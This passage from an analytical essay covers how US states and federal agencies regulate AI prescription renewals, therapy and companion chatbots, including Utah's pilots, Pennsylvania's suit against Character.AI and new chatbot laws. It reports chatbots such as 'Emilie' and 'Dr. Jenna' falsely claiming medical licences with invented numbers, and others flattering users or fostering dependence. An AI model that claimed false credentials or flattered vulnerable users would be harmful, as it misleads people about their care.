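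In October 2025, Doctronic and Utah signed the terms set out in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state's licensing division promised not to act against the company for letting software authorise renewals. It also promised not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI and serves only as the "named prescriber", without dealing with the patient. Privacy law still applies, and patients can still sue.

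| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Drugs | About 190, including antidepressants | 15 psychiatric drugs |
| Doctor checks before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 in each group of drugs | First 250 requests |
| Doctor checks afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% |
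| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly samples |
| Price | $4 a renewal | None in the state's summary |

### Who can use Legion's system

Legion's AI may renew a prescription only at the same dose. Patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist, and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. They are supposed to know they are dealing with AI, and they must opt in. They then prove their identity, show their prescription and answer questions about how they are doing.

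The 15 drugs include fluoxetine (Prozac), sertraline (Zoloft) and other treatments for depression and anxiety. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists exclusions including antipsychotics, lithium, sleeping pills and anything that needs a new laboratory test. The agreement also excludes all controlled substances, so Legion's AI could not renew the stimulants that Done sold.

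The AI must pass a case to a clinician if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy, worsening symptoms or severe side effects, or if the patient's identity or prescription does not match. Patients can ask for a clinician at any point, and pharmacists can also refer cases. But TechRepublic reports that urgent cases need only reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, which is far too long for someone who has just disclosed a plan for suicide.

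### What 98% agreement would show

To pass its two tests, Legion's AI can disagree with the reviewing doctors on no more than four of the first 250 requests and no more than nine of the next 1,000. These limits are strict, but if nearly every request deserves approval, an AI could meet them without identifying any that should be refused. Suppose doctors would refuse only one in 200 requests from these stable patients. A program that approved everything would then agree with them 99.5% of the time and pass both tests.

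A plain agreement rate also treats a missed case of mania and a needless referral as equal errors. Doctronic has to report its agreement rates separately for approvals and refusals, which would quickly reveal a program that never refused. For a later pilot of AI acne treatment, Utah also requires the system to miss none of the cases it must hand over. That test is better for psychiatric drugs too, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's summary of Legion's terms does not include it.

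Even a perfect result would not rule out rare harms. If one renewal in 2,000 led to serious harm, there would be a better than even chance that none of the first 1,250 did. Detecting the problem would then depend on the monthly samples and on reports from patients and pharmacists. Legion must report its complaints, adverse outcomes, approvals, refusals and agreement rates to the state each month.

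The company also has a financial interest in reviewers agreeing with the AI, because once they agree often enough, it can stop paying for a doctor to check every request. In a letter to the state, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that such supervision can turn into rubber-stamping. Cerebral's supervisors had a similar conflict of interest because they evaluated clinicians while having a prescribing target to meet. Utah's AI office says it verifies the companies' key figures and plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals.

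### Doctronic's early results

About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy published a short account in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When doctors and the AI disagreed, the reviewers rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measurements for later.

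State officials reported similar results to the medical licensing board in a presentation, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The presentation said that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that the AI generally erred towards caution. The slides give no rate for either comparison, and matching doctors would be a modest achievement if they often disagree about renewals.

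A doctor had to approve every renewal at that stage, and still did in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* The absence of serious incidents is therefore reassuring about doctors working with the AI, but it is little evidence of what would happen without them. Security researchers also found weaknesses that hostile users might exploit, though the state judged that existing safeguards substantially limit the danger to typical patients.

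Utah has tightened some of Doctronic's terms. Originally, the company could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on its list. It now needs 250 in each group of drugs. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Legion's 250 requests would average about 17 for each of its 15 drugs.

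### Would these terms have stopped Done?

This author's comparison with Done starts with the automatic refill. Done's software created a request each month even if the patient took no action. In Utah the patient has to request a renewal and then answer questions, so the system should not keep renewing drugs for someone who has died. Doctronic's AI must ask about side effects, new illnesses, other medicines and whether the drug still works, which is more than a clinician who spent 30 seconds on a Done refill could have covered.

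Utah's terms also address duplicate accounts, which were a problem at Cerebral. Doctronic must verify each person's identity, match it to the name on the pill bottle or label, and check a national prescription database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

Done's worst failure was the lack of follow-up, and Utah's main safeguard against this is a limit on renewals. After a certain number of renewals, which depends on the drug, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. Done's patients could go years without such a visit. But patients often contact their psychiatrist because a prescription is running out. If an AI renews it instead, some may have less contact with their doctor between required visits while still following the rules.

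The terms offer less protection when patients give misleading answers. A patient who learns that a certain answer delays a renewal can give a different one next time. Sertraline has little value on the illegal market, so few people have a reason to lie to get it, and diversion is a much smaller danger than it was with Adderall. But a depressed patient may hide suicidal thoughts for fear of losing the drug or being hospitalized, and someone becoming manic may feel wonderful and report no problems.

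A psychiatrist on a video call might notice that a patient is talking unusually fast, and a relative might notice sooner. Three mothers warned Done about their children, but the company kept prescribing. Utah accepts complaints from the public, but its summary of Legion's terms describes no way for a relative to make the AI stop and call a doctor. Adding one would be inexpensive, though the clinic would need to protect patients from malicious or mistaken reports.

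The other large gap is a possible financial incentive to avoid referring patients to doctors. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal. The state says its agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to doctors, and that patients can ask for a free consultation with a doctor at any hour. But a doctor's time presumably costs much more than $4, since Doctronic listed its ordinary video visits at $39, so each avoided consultation would save the company money.

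If Legion charges a monthly subscription for renewals, its income will depend on patients staying on their drugs, as Done's did. Many people with depression need long-term treatment, and a company can profit from providing it properly. But some patients should eventually reduce their dose or stop, and Legion's AI can only renew prescriptions or refer patients, so it can't make either change itself.

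Doctronic may not sell users' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form, a condition that would have prevented much of Cerebral's data sharing. Its agreement sets no similar limits on growth targets, doctors' pay, or the number of renewals issued under one doctor's name. At Done, David Brody was convicted partly because he signed prescriptions for people he had never evaluated. In Utah, once the AI reaches the later phases, a doctor may lawfully let renewals go out under their name without reviewing them. Patients then depend almost entirely on the software and the state's audits for protection.

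Those audits are an improvement on the oversight of Done, where the government learned what was happening from journalists. Utah receives monthly reports and can cancel a pilot without a trial. Cancelling Legion's pilot should also do less damage than closing a clinic, because patients would still have a psychiatrist who could renew the drug.

### Access and its critics

The state's case for Legion is that most Utah counties have too few mental health providers, leaving up to 500,000 people without adequate care. Faster renewals could prevent gaps in treatment and free clinicians for patients with harder problems. Running out of an antidepressant can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, so a quick renewal is useful even to someone who already has a doctor.

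Most of those 500,000 people could not use the system, however, because it requires an existing prescription and a psychiatrist. They would benefit only if psychiatrists used the time it saves to see new patients. Some psychiatrists have asked what problem the pilot solves, according to Ben's Bites' *Utah launches a one-year pilot program*, which summarizes The Verge's reporting.

Doctors' objections to Doctronic go further. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. He added that when he sees patients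 after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed, so an old prescription may no longer suit them.

Doctronic replies to this kind of objection by pointing out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. A set of careful questions could make renewals safer than that, but patients could lose something if the system replaces a proper review by a psychiatrist. Doctronic's agreement does not require a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so the pilot may not settle which of these is closer to the truth.

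In October, before Legion had renewed any prescriptions, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually work without a doctor reviewing each decision, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). None of the prescribing pilots includes controlled substances. The state's AI office has not permanently ruled them out, but it says it will require more evidence where the risk is greater.

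The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has so far left the matter largely to the states. In July a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, but wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Several legal scholars cited by Public Citizen think such software is probably a medical device. Utah's agreement would not protect Doctronic if the FDA reached the same conclusion.

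## Can licensing and medical-device law govern chatbots?

Every stimulant prescription at Cerebral and Done required a clinician with a state licence and a DEA registration, so the authorities could revoke either credential or prosecute the clinician who signed. Ruthia He had neither credential, but prosecutors charged her over prescriptions that other people had signed.

The company that runs an emotional support chatbot is the obvious party to hold responsible, but in most places it needs no licence, so regulators have none to revoke. States have instead turned to the laws on who may practise medicine or therapy. The FDA can require a company to get authorisation before selling a chatbot as a treatment, which is the nearest equivalent to a prescriber's registration. Both approaches depend heavily on what the company or its chatbot claims to be.

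### A psychiatrist called Emilie

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, for the unlawful practice of medicine. The state relied on its decades-old Medical Practice Act. It did not need an AI statute, as the law firm Duane Morris points out in its commentary *No AI Law, No Problem*.

The case rests on one conversation, described in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and, from the many characters listed, picked Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. It mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him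 for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

Emilie also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a British registration. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, the chatbot said it was licensed there too and gave a medical licence number that was not valid in the state.

The act forbids anyone to practise medicine, or attempt to offer it, without a licence. The board can ask a court to stop an offender without showing that any individual was injured. This is a large advantage, because it is hard to prove that a chatbot made a particular person ill. The provision the state quotes also contains nothing about what the offender knew, which was the hardest thing to prove against telehealth executives under *Ruan*.

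The remedy is correspondingly modest. *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania asked the court to order the company to "cease and desist" from practising medicine unlawfully. Governor Shapiro's administration said it also wanted a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case was pending. An injunction can stop the conduct, but it doesn't make a company pay for what it has already done.

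### The company's defence

Character.AI has said that its platform is for entertainment and that it warns users not to rely on chatbots for professional advice, according to Keystone Newsroom. The state considers the warnings inadequate. The defence has some merit, since many people use the site for fiction, and a story may include a doctor. But someone who asks a character whether it is licensed in their state may no longer be treating it as fiction, and an on-screen warning does little for that person if the character then says yes.

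The company could also point out that a user created Emilie. The state argues that Character Technologies broke the law by allowing the character to present itself as a doctor. Responsibility is hard to divide because a user presumably wrote the short description, but the company's model composed the conversation, and nothing in the state's account suggests that the user supplied the licence number. The company might invoke the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, though it is unsettled how far that law covers text a company's own model writes.

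By April 17, 2026, users had interacted with Emilie, a Character.AI character, about 45,500 times. That total may include many interactions by the same user, and it doesn't show how many users believed they were talking to a psychiatrist. Character.AI had more than 18 million user-made characters, so removing Emilie alone would achieve very little.

The court does not appear to have ruled before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania could probably keep seeking an injunction. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's chatbots had posed as licensed professionals, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*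 (2026). They want any buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports.

When Cerebral settled, prosecutors required it to write its obligations into any contract to sell the business. Pennsylvania has no such agreement with Character Technologies. If the company were sold and no court order bound the buyer, the state might have to sue again to stop Emilie or a similar character from treating users as patients.

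### Five more false licences

Chatbots on platforms other than Character.AI have also claimed professional credentials. In 2025, 404 Media tried therapy chatbots on Meta's AI Studio for weeks, and most of those it pressed for credentials gave licence numbers and listed degrees. One offered to help the reporter check its number with a licensing board.

In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, written for the news organisation Spotlight PA, White (2026) repeated the state's test on ten popular companion and role-playing services. He chose a ready-made doctor character or described his own, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five of the services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when he asked for one. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", a character with more than 1,300 followers, gave the number 12345.

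The Replika result is less worrying than those for Dr. Jenna and Emilie. Replika's character at first said it couldn't give medical advice and suggested a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after White told it that it was a doctor, and a user who has given a chatbot that role is unlikely to be misled by it. Strangers could come across Dr. Jenna and Emilie, which is much closer to what licensing law is meant to prevent.

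Kindroid told White that its model makes up a licence number to suit the role, much as it would make up a patient's history, and cannot check the state's register. That is a fair description of how language models work. To prevent this, a company could train its model to refuse requests for credentials, or check each reply for a licence number before sending it. In the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

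But those three are also the assistants that most people use for emotional support. A company can pass this test and still have a chatbot that agrees with delusions or encourages dependence. An honest chatbot may also give bad advice. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White about a study she co-wrote, in which common language models gave an accurate diagnosis about 76% of the time. She said their error rate was more than double that of an average doctor.

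Clinicians at Cerebral and Done held real licences but often provided poor care, which licensing boards can investigate. In a case like Pennsylvania's, the false claim to a licence is the easiest thing to prove, so Character.AI might satisfy an injunction by changing Emilie's description to "a good listener" and stopping it from claiming credentials. Emilie could still talk with users about depression much as before.

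### What the therapy bans forbid

Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025. The Illinois law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, forbids anyone to offer or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

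The Illinois law also restricts how human therapists use AI. They may use AI for administration, such as scheduling and billing, and for support work, such as preparing notes, as long as they remain responsible for it. They need the client's written consent before using AI with a recorded session. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself, or detect clients' emotions. AI can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

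Nevada's law focuses more on the companies. They may not claim or imply that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or call it a therapist, psychiatrist or counsellor. They also may not offer a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The penalty can reach $15,000 per violation. Human providers in Nevada may use AI for administrative work but not to treat patients directly.

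Other states regulate only what an AI system is called. A 2026 Tennessee law forbids companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. California's AB 489 covers chatbots that pose as licensed health professionals or mislead people about their credentials. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

| State | What the law targets | Could it cover a chatbot that never claims to be a professional? |
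|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Yes, if its conversations count as therapy |
| Nevada | Claims to provide care, and systems programmed to provide it | Yes, if the company built it for that purpose |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a mental health professional | Probably not |
| California | Misleading signs of a health professional's credentials | Probably not |
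| Oregon | Nursing titles | No |

The number of states with a "ban" depends on which of these laws one counts. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November. It leaves out California and Oregon but includes Tennessee, whose law, like theirs, concerns claims more than conversations. The total would be lower if it included only laws against providing the service, and higher if it included every law against false titles.

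### Calling it wellness

Critics usually object that a company can escape these bans by changing how it describes its product. Illinois exempts publicly available self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy, and Nevada has a similar exception. Both exceptions are sensible, since without them a state might regulate books about anxiety. But a chatbot can lead a user through the same exercises as a therapist while its maker calls it a self-help tool.

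At least one company has changed its wording in this way. Earkick, a small mental health app, had described its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" but began calling it a "chatbot for self care" in September 2025, weeks after the Illinois law passed. The company had started using therapeutic terms because its users did, and because the terms helped people find the app in searches. The new label may still do some good, since a person with severe depression might expect less from a self-care chatbot and be more willing to look for treatment elsewhere.

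On paper, the Illinois law is harder to avoid than its critics suggest. Its definition of therapy includes services to "improve" mental health, so a regulator could argue that a self-care chatbot provides therapy, whatever its maker calls it. The same argument could apply to ChatGPT when someone asks for help with panic attacks. No fines under the Illinois or Nevada law seem to be public, so it is uncertain whether either state would make this argument or whether a court would accept it. A company could also argue that a ban on conversation restricts free speech, a defence that Done could hardly have used for its prescriptions.

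The bans have affected companies anyway. Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in Illinois and asked would-be users there to write to their legislators. It complained that the state had banned products like Ash while leaving alone the chatbots that had caused the concern. Slingshot had an obvious interest in saying so, but people in Illinois who wanted to talk to a chatbot about depression could still use general assistants, which, unlike Ash, weren't designed for that purpose.

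Illinois law may also prohibit the closely supervised arrangement that researchers tested in the Therabot trial. A clinic offering it as an ordinary service would apparently break the state's ban on AI communicating therapeutically with clients, even if a psychologist checked every message. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help, but not chatbots that the FDA has authorised as treatments.

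### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Under federal law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA determines intended use mainly from the company's labels, advertisements and other statements, but it can also consider how the company designed and distributed the product. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also leaves alone low-risk products intended only for "general wellness", including many that promise relaxation or help with stress.

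A chatbot that "treats generalised anxiety disorder" is therefore probably a device, and its maker needs evidence that it is safe and effective. The maker probably needs no such evidence if it says the same chatbot "helps you manage everyday stress". This distinction makes sense for a breathing exercise but less sense for a program that can discuss anything, because the company's description is a poor guide to what a suicidal user will ask or how the program will answer.

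The FDA could look beyond how a company describes its chatbot. The agency's wellness policy covers only low-risk products, and a company that designs a chatbot to respond to symptoms of depression has arguably shown that it intends a medical use. That argument is much weaker for a general assistant like ChatGPT. OpenAI knows that many people use it for emotional support, but that doesn't mean OpenAI intends that use. If knowing about a use were enough to make a product a medical device, the FDA might have to regulate search engines as well.

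The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative therapy chatbots. The agency asked the panel about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, then about a version sold without a prescription, one that also diagnosed its users, and one for children. The panel discussed what trials such products would need, how they should respond to a crisis, and how companies should monitor them after release. Its advice was not binding, and it concerned products whose makers want to sell them as treatments, which largely excludes companion chatbots and general assistants.

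In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness policy, mainly giving more freedom to wearable devices that measure things such as blood pressure, but kept the basic division between wellness and treatment. That month it also began accepting applications for TEMPO, a pilot covering digital devices for several chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Under the pilot, the FDA can let selected companies supply a device to certain Medicare patients before it is authorised, provided the companies collect data on how well it works. This arrangement resembles Utah's agreements on AI prescription renewals. As of July, the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot.

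### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health had tried to become an FDA-regulated company. Alison Darcy, a research psychologist, founded it in 2017, and around 1.5 million people used its chatbot. The chatbot chose its replies from text that staff had written, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, so the company knew in advance what the chatbot could tell a user. In 2021 the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with the agency during development but is not permission to sell.

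Darcy told STAT that she closed Woebot in June 2025 largely because meeting the FDA's requirements was costly and difficult. Language models could hold a far more natural conversation than Woebot, but switching to one would have required new evidence, and the FDA had not settled how a company should show that a treatment based on a language model was safe. OpenAI avoided this difficulty with ChatGPT because it did not claim that ChatGPT treated anything.

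This is a founder's account of why her own product failed, and regulation was probably not the only reason. A scripted chatbot might have lost its users to ChatGPT even if FDA authorisation had been quick and free. The closure is also not evidence that the FDA asked for too much, because a company that wants to treat postpartum depression should have to show that its product works.

A company can avoid the process by promising less. Cheaper and clearer requirements would help future companies like Woebot, and TEMPO may be a step in that direction. But they would not give the maker of a popular general assistant any reason to apply, since it already has the users and would gain mainly new obligations.

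## What can consumer-protection law, companion-bot laws and lawsuits do?

A company can often avoid medical-device law by calling its chatbot entertainment or self-help. Consumer-protection law is harder to avoid because it applies to almost anything sold to the public. Twelve states have also passed laws about companion chatbots, and families have sued companies under ordinary rules on defective products.

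### What the companion laws have in common

By September 2026, companion-chatbot laws were in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine other states had passed laws that take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, compared all twelve in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

These laws all require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or an intent to self-harm, and referring those users to a crisis service. All but New York and Rhode Island added duties towards minors, such as blocking sexual content and giving parents some control.

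Few users seem to mistake a chatbot for a person, so telling them it isn't human does little. Most people who grieved for a changed Replika companion presumably knew it was software and became attached anyway. Crisis referrals are more useful, especially to someone who has told nobody else, but they don't change the rest of the conversation. When Adam Raine's family sued, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Oregon's law addresses this weakness by requiring companies to use clinical best practices to decide what the chatbot does if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

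A few provisions concern commercial incentives. According to Tobey and colleagues, companies' duties towards minors generally include taking reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from maximising engagement, for example by offering points or rewards, and from manipulating children emotionally, such as by discouraging them from asking an adult for help. Points are easy to regulate because companies add them deliberately. But many people formed a daily habit of using ChatGPT without them, and a chatbot's agreement, memory and affection can also bring users back. New York and California addressed some of those features in the autumn of 2026.

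### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second companion-chatbot law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, or ask unprompted questions about the child's emotions. It also may not encourage secrecy, isolation or self-harm.

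The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, including both general assistants and companions. It exempts customer-service and technical tools only if they cannot discuss anything else. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft would cover homework tools and coding assistants, which did not pose the dangers the bill was meant to address. A program that only corrects code does not pose those dangers, but a narrower law could have missed ChatGPT.

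The wording is a bigger problem than the scope. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. It applies to features that produce the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, so a single gushing reply might be a violation, and no current language model can reliably avoid writing one.

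One of New York's rules could make a chatbot less safe. It forbids using information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. This makes it harder to build the intimate, personalised relationships that keep users attached. But if a girl says on Monday that she wants to die and asks on Tuesday about painkillers, the chatbot should connect the two. Unlike California's law, New York's has no exception for information needed to keep a child safe. The state's older crisis-protocol law still applies, and the attorney general can issue rules, which might resolve the conflict.

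Another clause addresses engagement directly, but it bans only output that optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. The company writes those guardrails, and weaker ones leave less to override. A chatbot may comply while doing everything possible within its guardrails to bring a child back the next day.

Only the attorney general can sue under the New York law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, refunds, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law counts affiliates and beneficial owners as operators, and courts must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to escape responsibility. These provisions address the possibility that a chatbot company hides behind a second business, as Done allegedly did.

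### California's audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on September 10, 2026. Lawmakers called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and passed it 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Its main duties begin on July 1, 2027.

If a company lets children use its chatbot, the statute, available from CalMatters (2026), requires it to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version. The company must document the assessment and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If the statute had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to assess the risks to minors before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI could still have chosen which tests to run, but it would have had to describe them in writing.

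Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to stop their chatbots from flattering children excessively, expressing romantic interest in them, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or discouraging them from taking breaks. A chatbot may not ask a child to buy something to keep the relationship going. These rules would cover several of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected when they said goodbye to companion chatbots. The rules are also more workable than New York's bans, because a company that seriously tried to prevent flattery would not break the law each time its chatbot flattered a child.

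By default, a child's chatbot must not send push notifications or carry memories from one conversation to the next, though the rules make some allowance for stored chats from age 16. Use is limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The time limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's.

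| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Flattery of minors | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Banned |
| Time limits | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | None |
| Independent audits | First due by January 1, 2029, then every two years | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |
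| Who may sue | Attorney general, certain local prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Attorney general |

The most unusual feature of California's law is its audit requirement. An outside auditor examines whether the company followed the rules and signs the findings under penalty of perjury. The auditor may see any documents reasonably necessary for the job, which could include unpublished test results. But the audit measures only compliance with this law, which neither bars a company from giving managers a target for daily users nor requires an auditor to report one.

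Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need an audit until 2032. The first audits will therefore cover companies such as OpenAI and Google, while most makers of companion apps will probably be exempt for years. The exemption spares small companies an expensive process, but it also delays scrutiny of the products designed to form relationships with users.

Adam's Law has two provisions that would have been useful at Done. Companies must give outsiders, such as worried relatives, a way to report danger to a child. If a company warns a parent of an imminent danger, or learns that the child was seriously hurt or died, it must also keep for at least three years its records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. However, the law does not say how quickly a company must respond to relatives' reports, and Done ignored those it received.

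A child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, can sue for damages if the company broke the rules on crisis response, default settings or harmful replies. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Families can't sue under this law over a missing audit or risk assessment, so public prosecutors have to enforce those duties.

### How little protects adults

Most of the new protections cover only minors. California's duties towards adults come from its 2025 law, which requires a company to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*. That remedy is real, but the two duties are modest, and an adult can't sue under the law just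 because a chatbot flattered him for six months.

New York may unintentionally protect some adults. A company can offer the twelve features only after checking that a user is not a minor, and it cannot simply accept the user's claim to be an adult. Adults who refuse an age check should therefore get the restricted version. In California, a company can avoid determining ages by giving everyone the protections meant for children. Few companies are likely to do this, because the two-hour daily limit would then apply to adults too.

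There are good reasons to treat adults differently from minors. Many adults want a companion that flirts or remembers them, and a state ban would override a choice that does most of them little or no harm. But adults face risks too. Done's patients were adults, and so were the participants in the studies that linked chatbot design to attachment.

Federal politics also encourage states to focus on children. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he called for federal legislation that would override many state rules but not child-safety laws. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but it gives legislators who want their bills to survive a reason to focus them on protecting minors.

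### Who helped to write the rules

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. OpenAI had earlier worked on a ballot measure with Common Sense Media, the children's nonprofit. They paused it, and California's legislators built on its framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a parallel bill. But a business coalition opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers amended it, in the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026).

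Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions imposed a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors, sent full audit reports to the attorney general, required an annual public report on those reports, and allowed punitive damages. The final law has none of these provisions. The attorney general now receives a summary and may demand the full report only for cause. The successive texts don't show who asked for each change, and some changes may have been needed to pass a law at all. In 2025 Newsom rejected a stricter bill because he feared it would effectively ban chatbots for children.

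In New York, Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed her bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Technology and business groups opposed the bill, but the Assembly passed it unanimously. Common Sense Media was working against much of the industry there, although it worked with the largest chatbot company in another state.

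*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to exempt some of their key products from these laws. Consulting companies is sensible because they know things about their chatbots that legislators don't. The danger is greatest when they help write the definitions, which determine whether a law covers general assistants.

### Federal investigations and state lawsuits

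In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they made money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they tested for harm to children. It used a power meant for studying an industry, not for punishing a particular company. The commission does not appear to have published any findings. A similar study of social media took almost four years, so this one may not be unusually slow.

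The agency then sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026) lists safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI among the subjects. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The listed subjects are much broader than emotional support, but a subpoena can obtain the kind of internal message that showed why Cerebral wanted more prescriptions. No study of a chatbot's replies could reveal such messages.

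Under consumer-protection law, an agency can mainly argue that a practice is deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC's case against Cerebral rested largely on deception about data and cancellation. Deception is probably the easier argument against chatbot companies too, because a court can compare what a company told the public with what its own tests had shown. To prove unfairness, the agency would have to weigh a chatbot's harms against its benefits, and there is little evidence on either.

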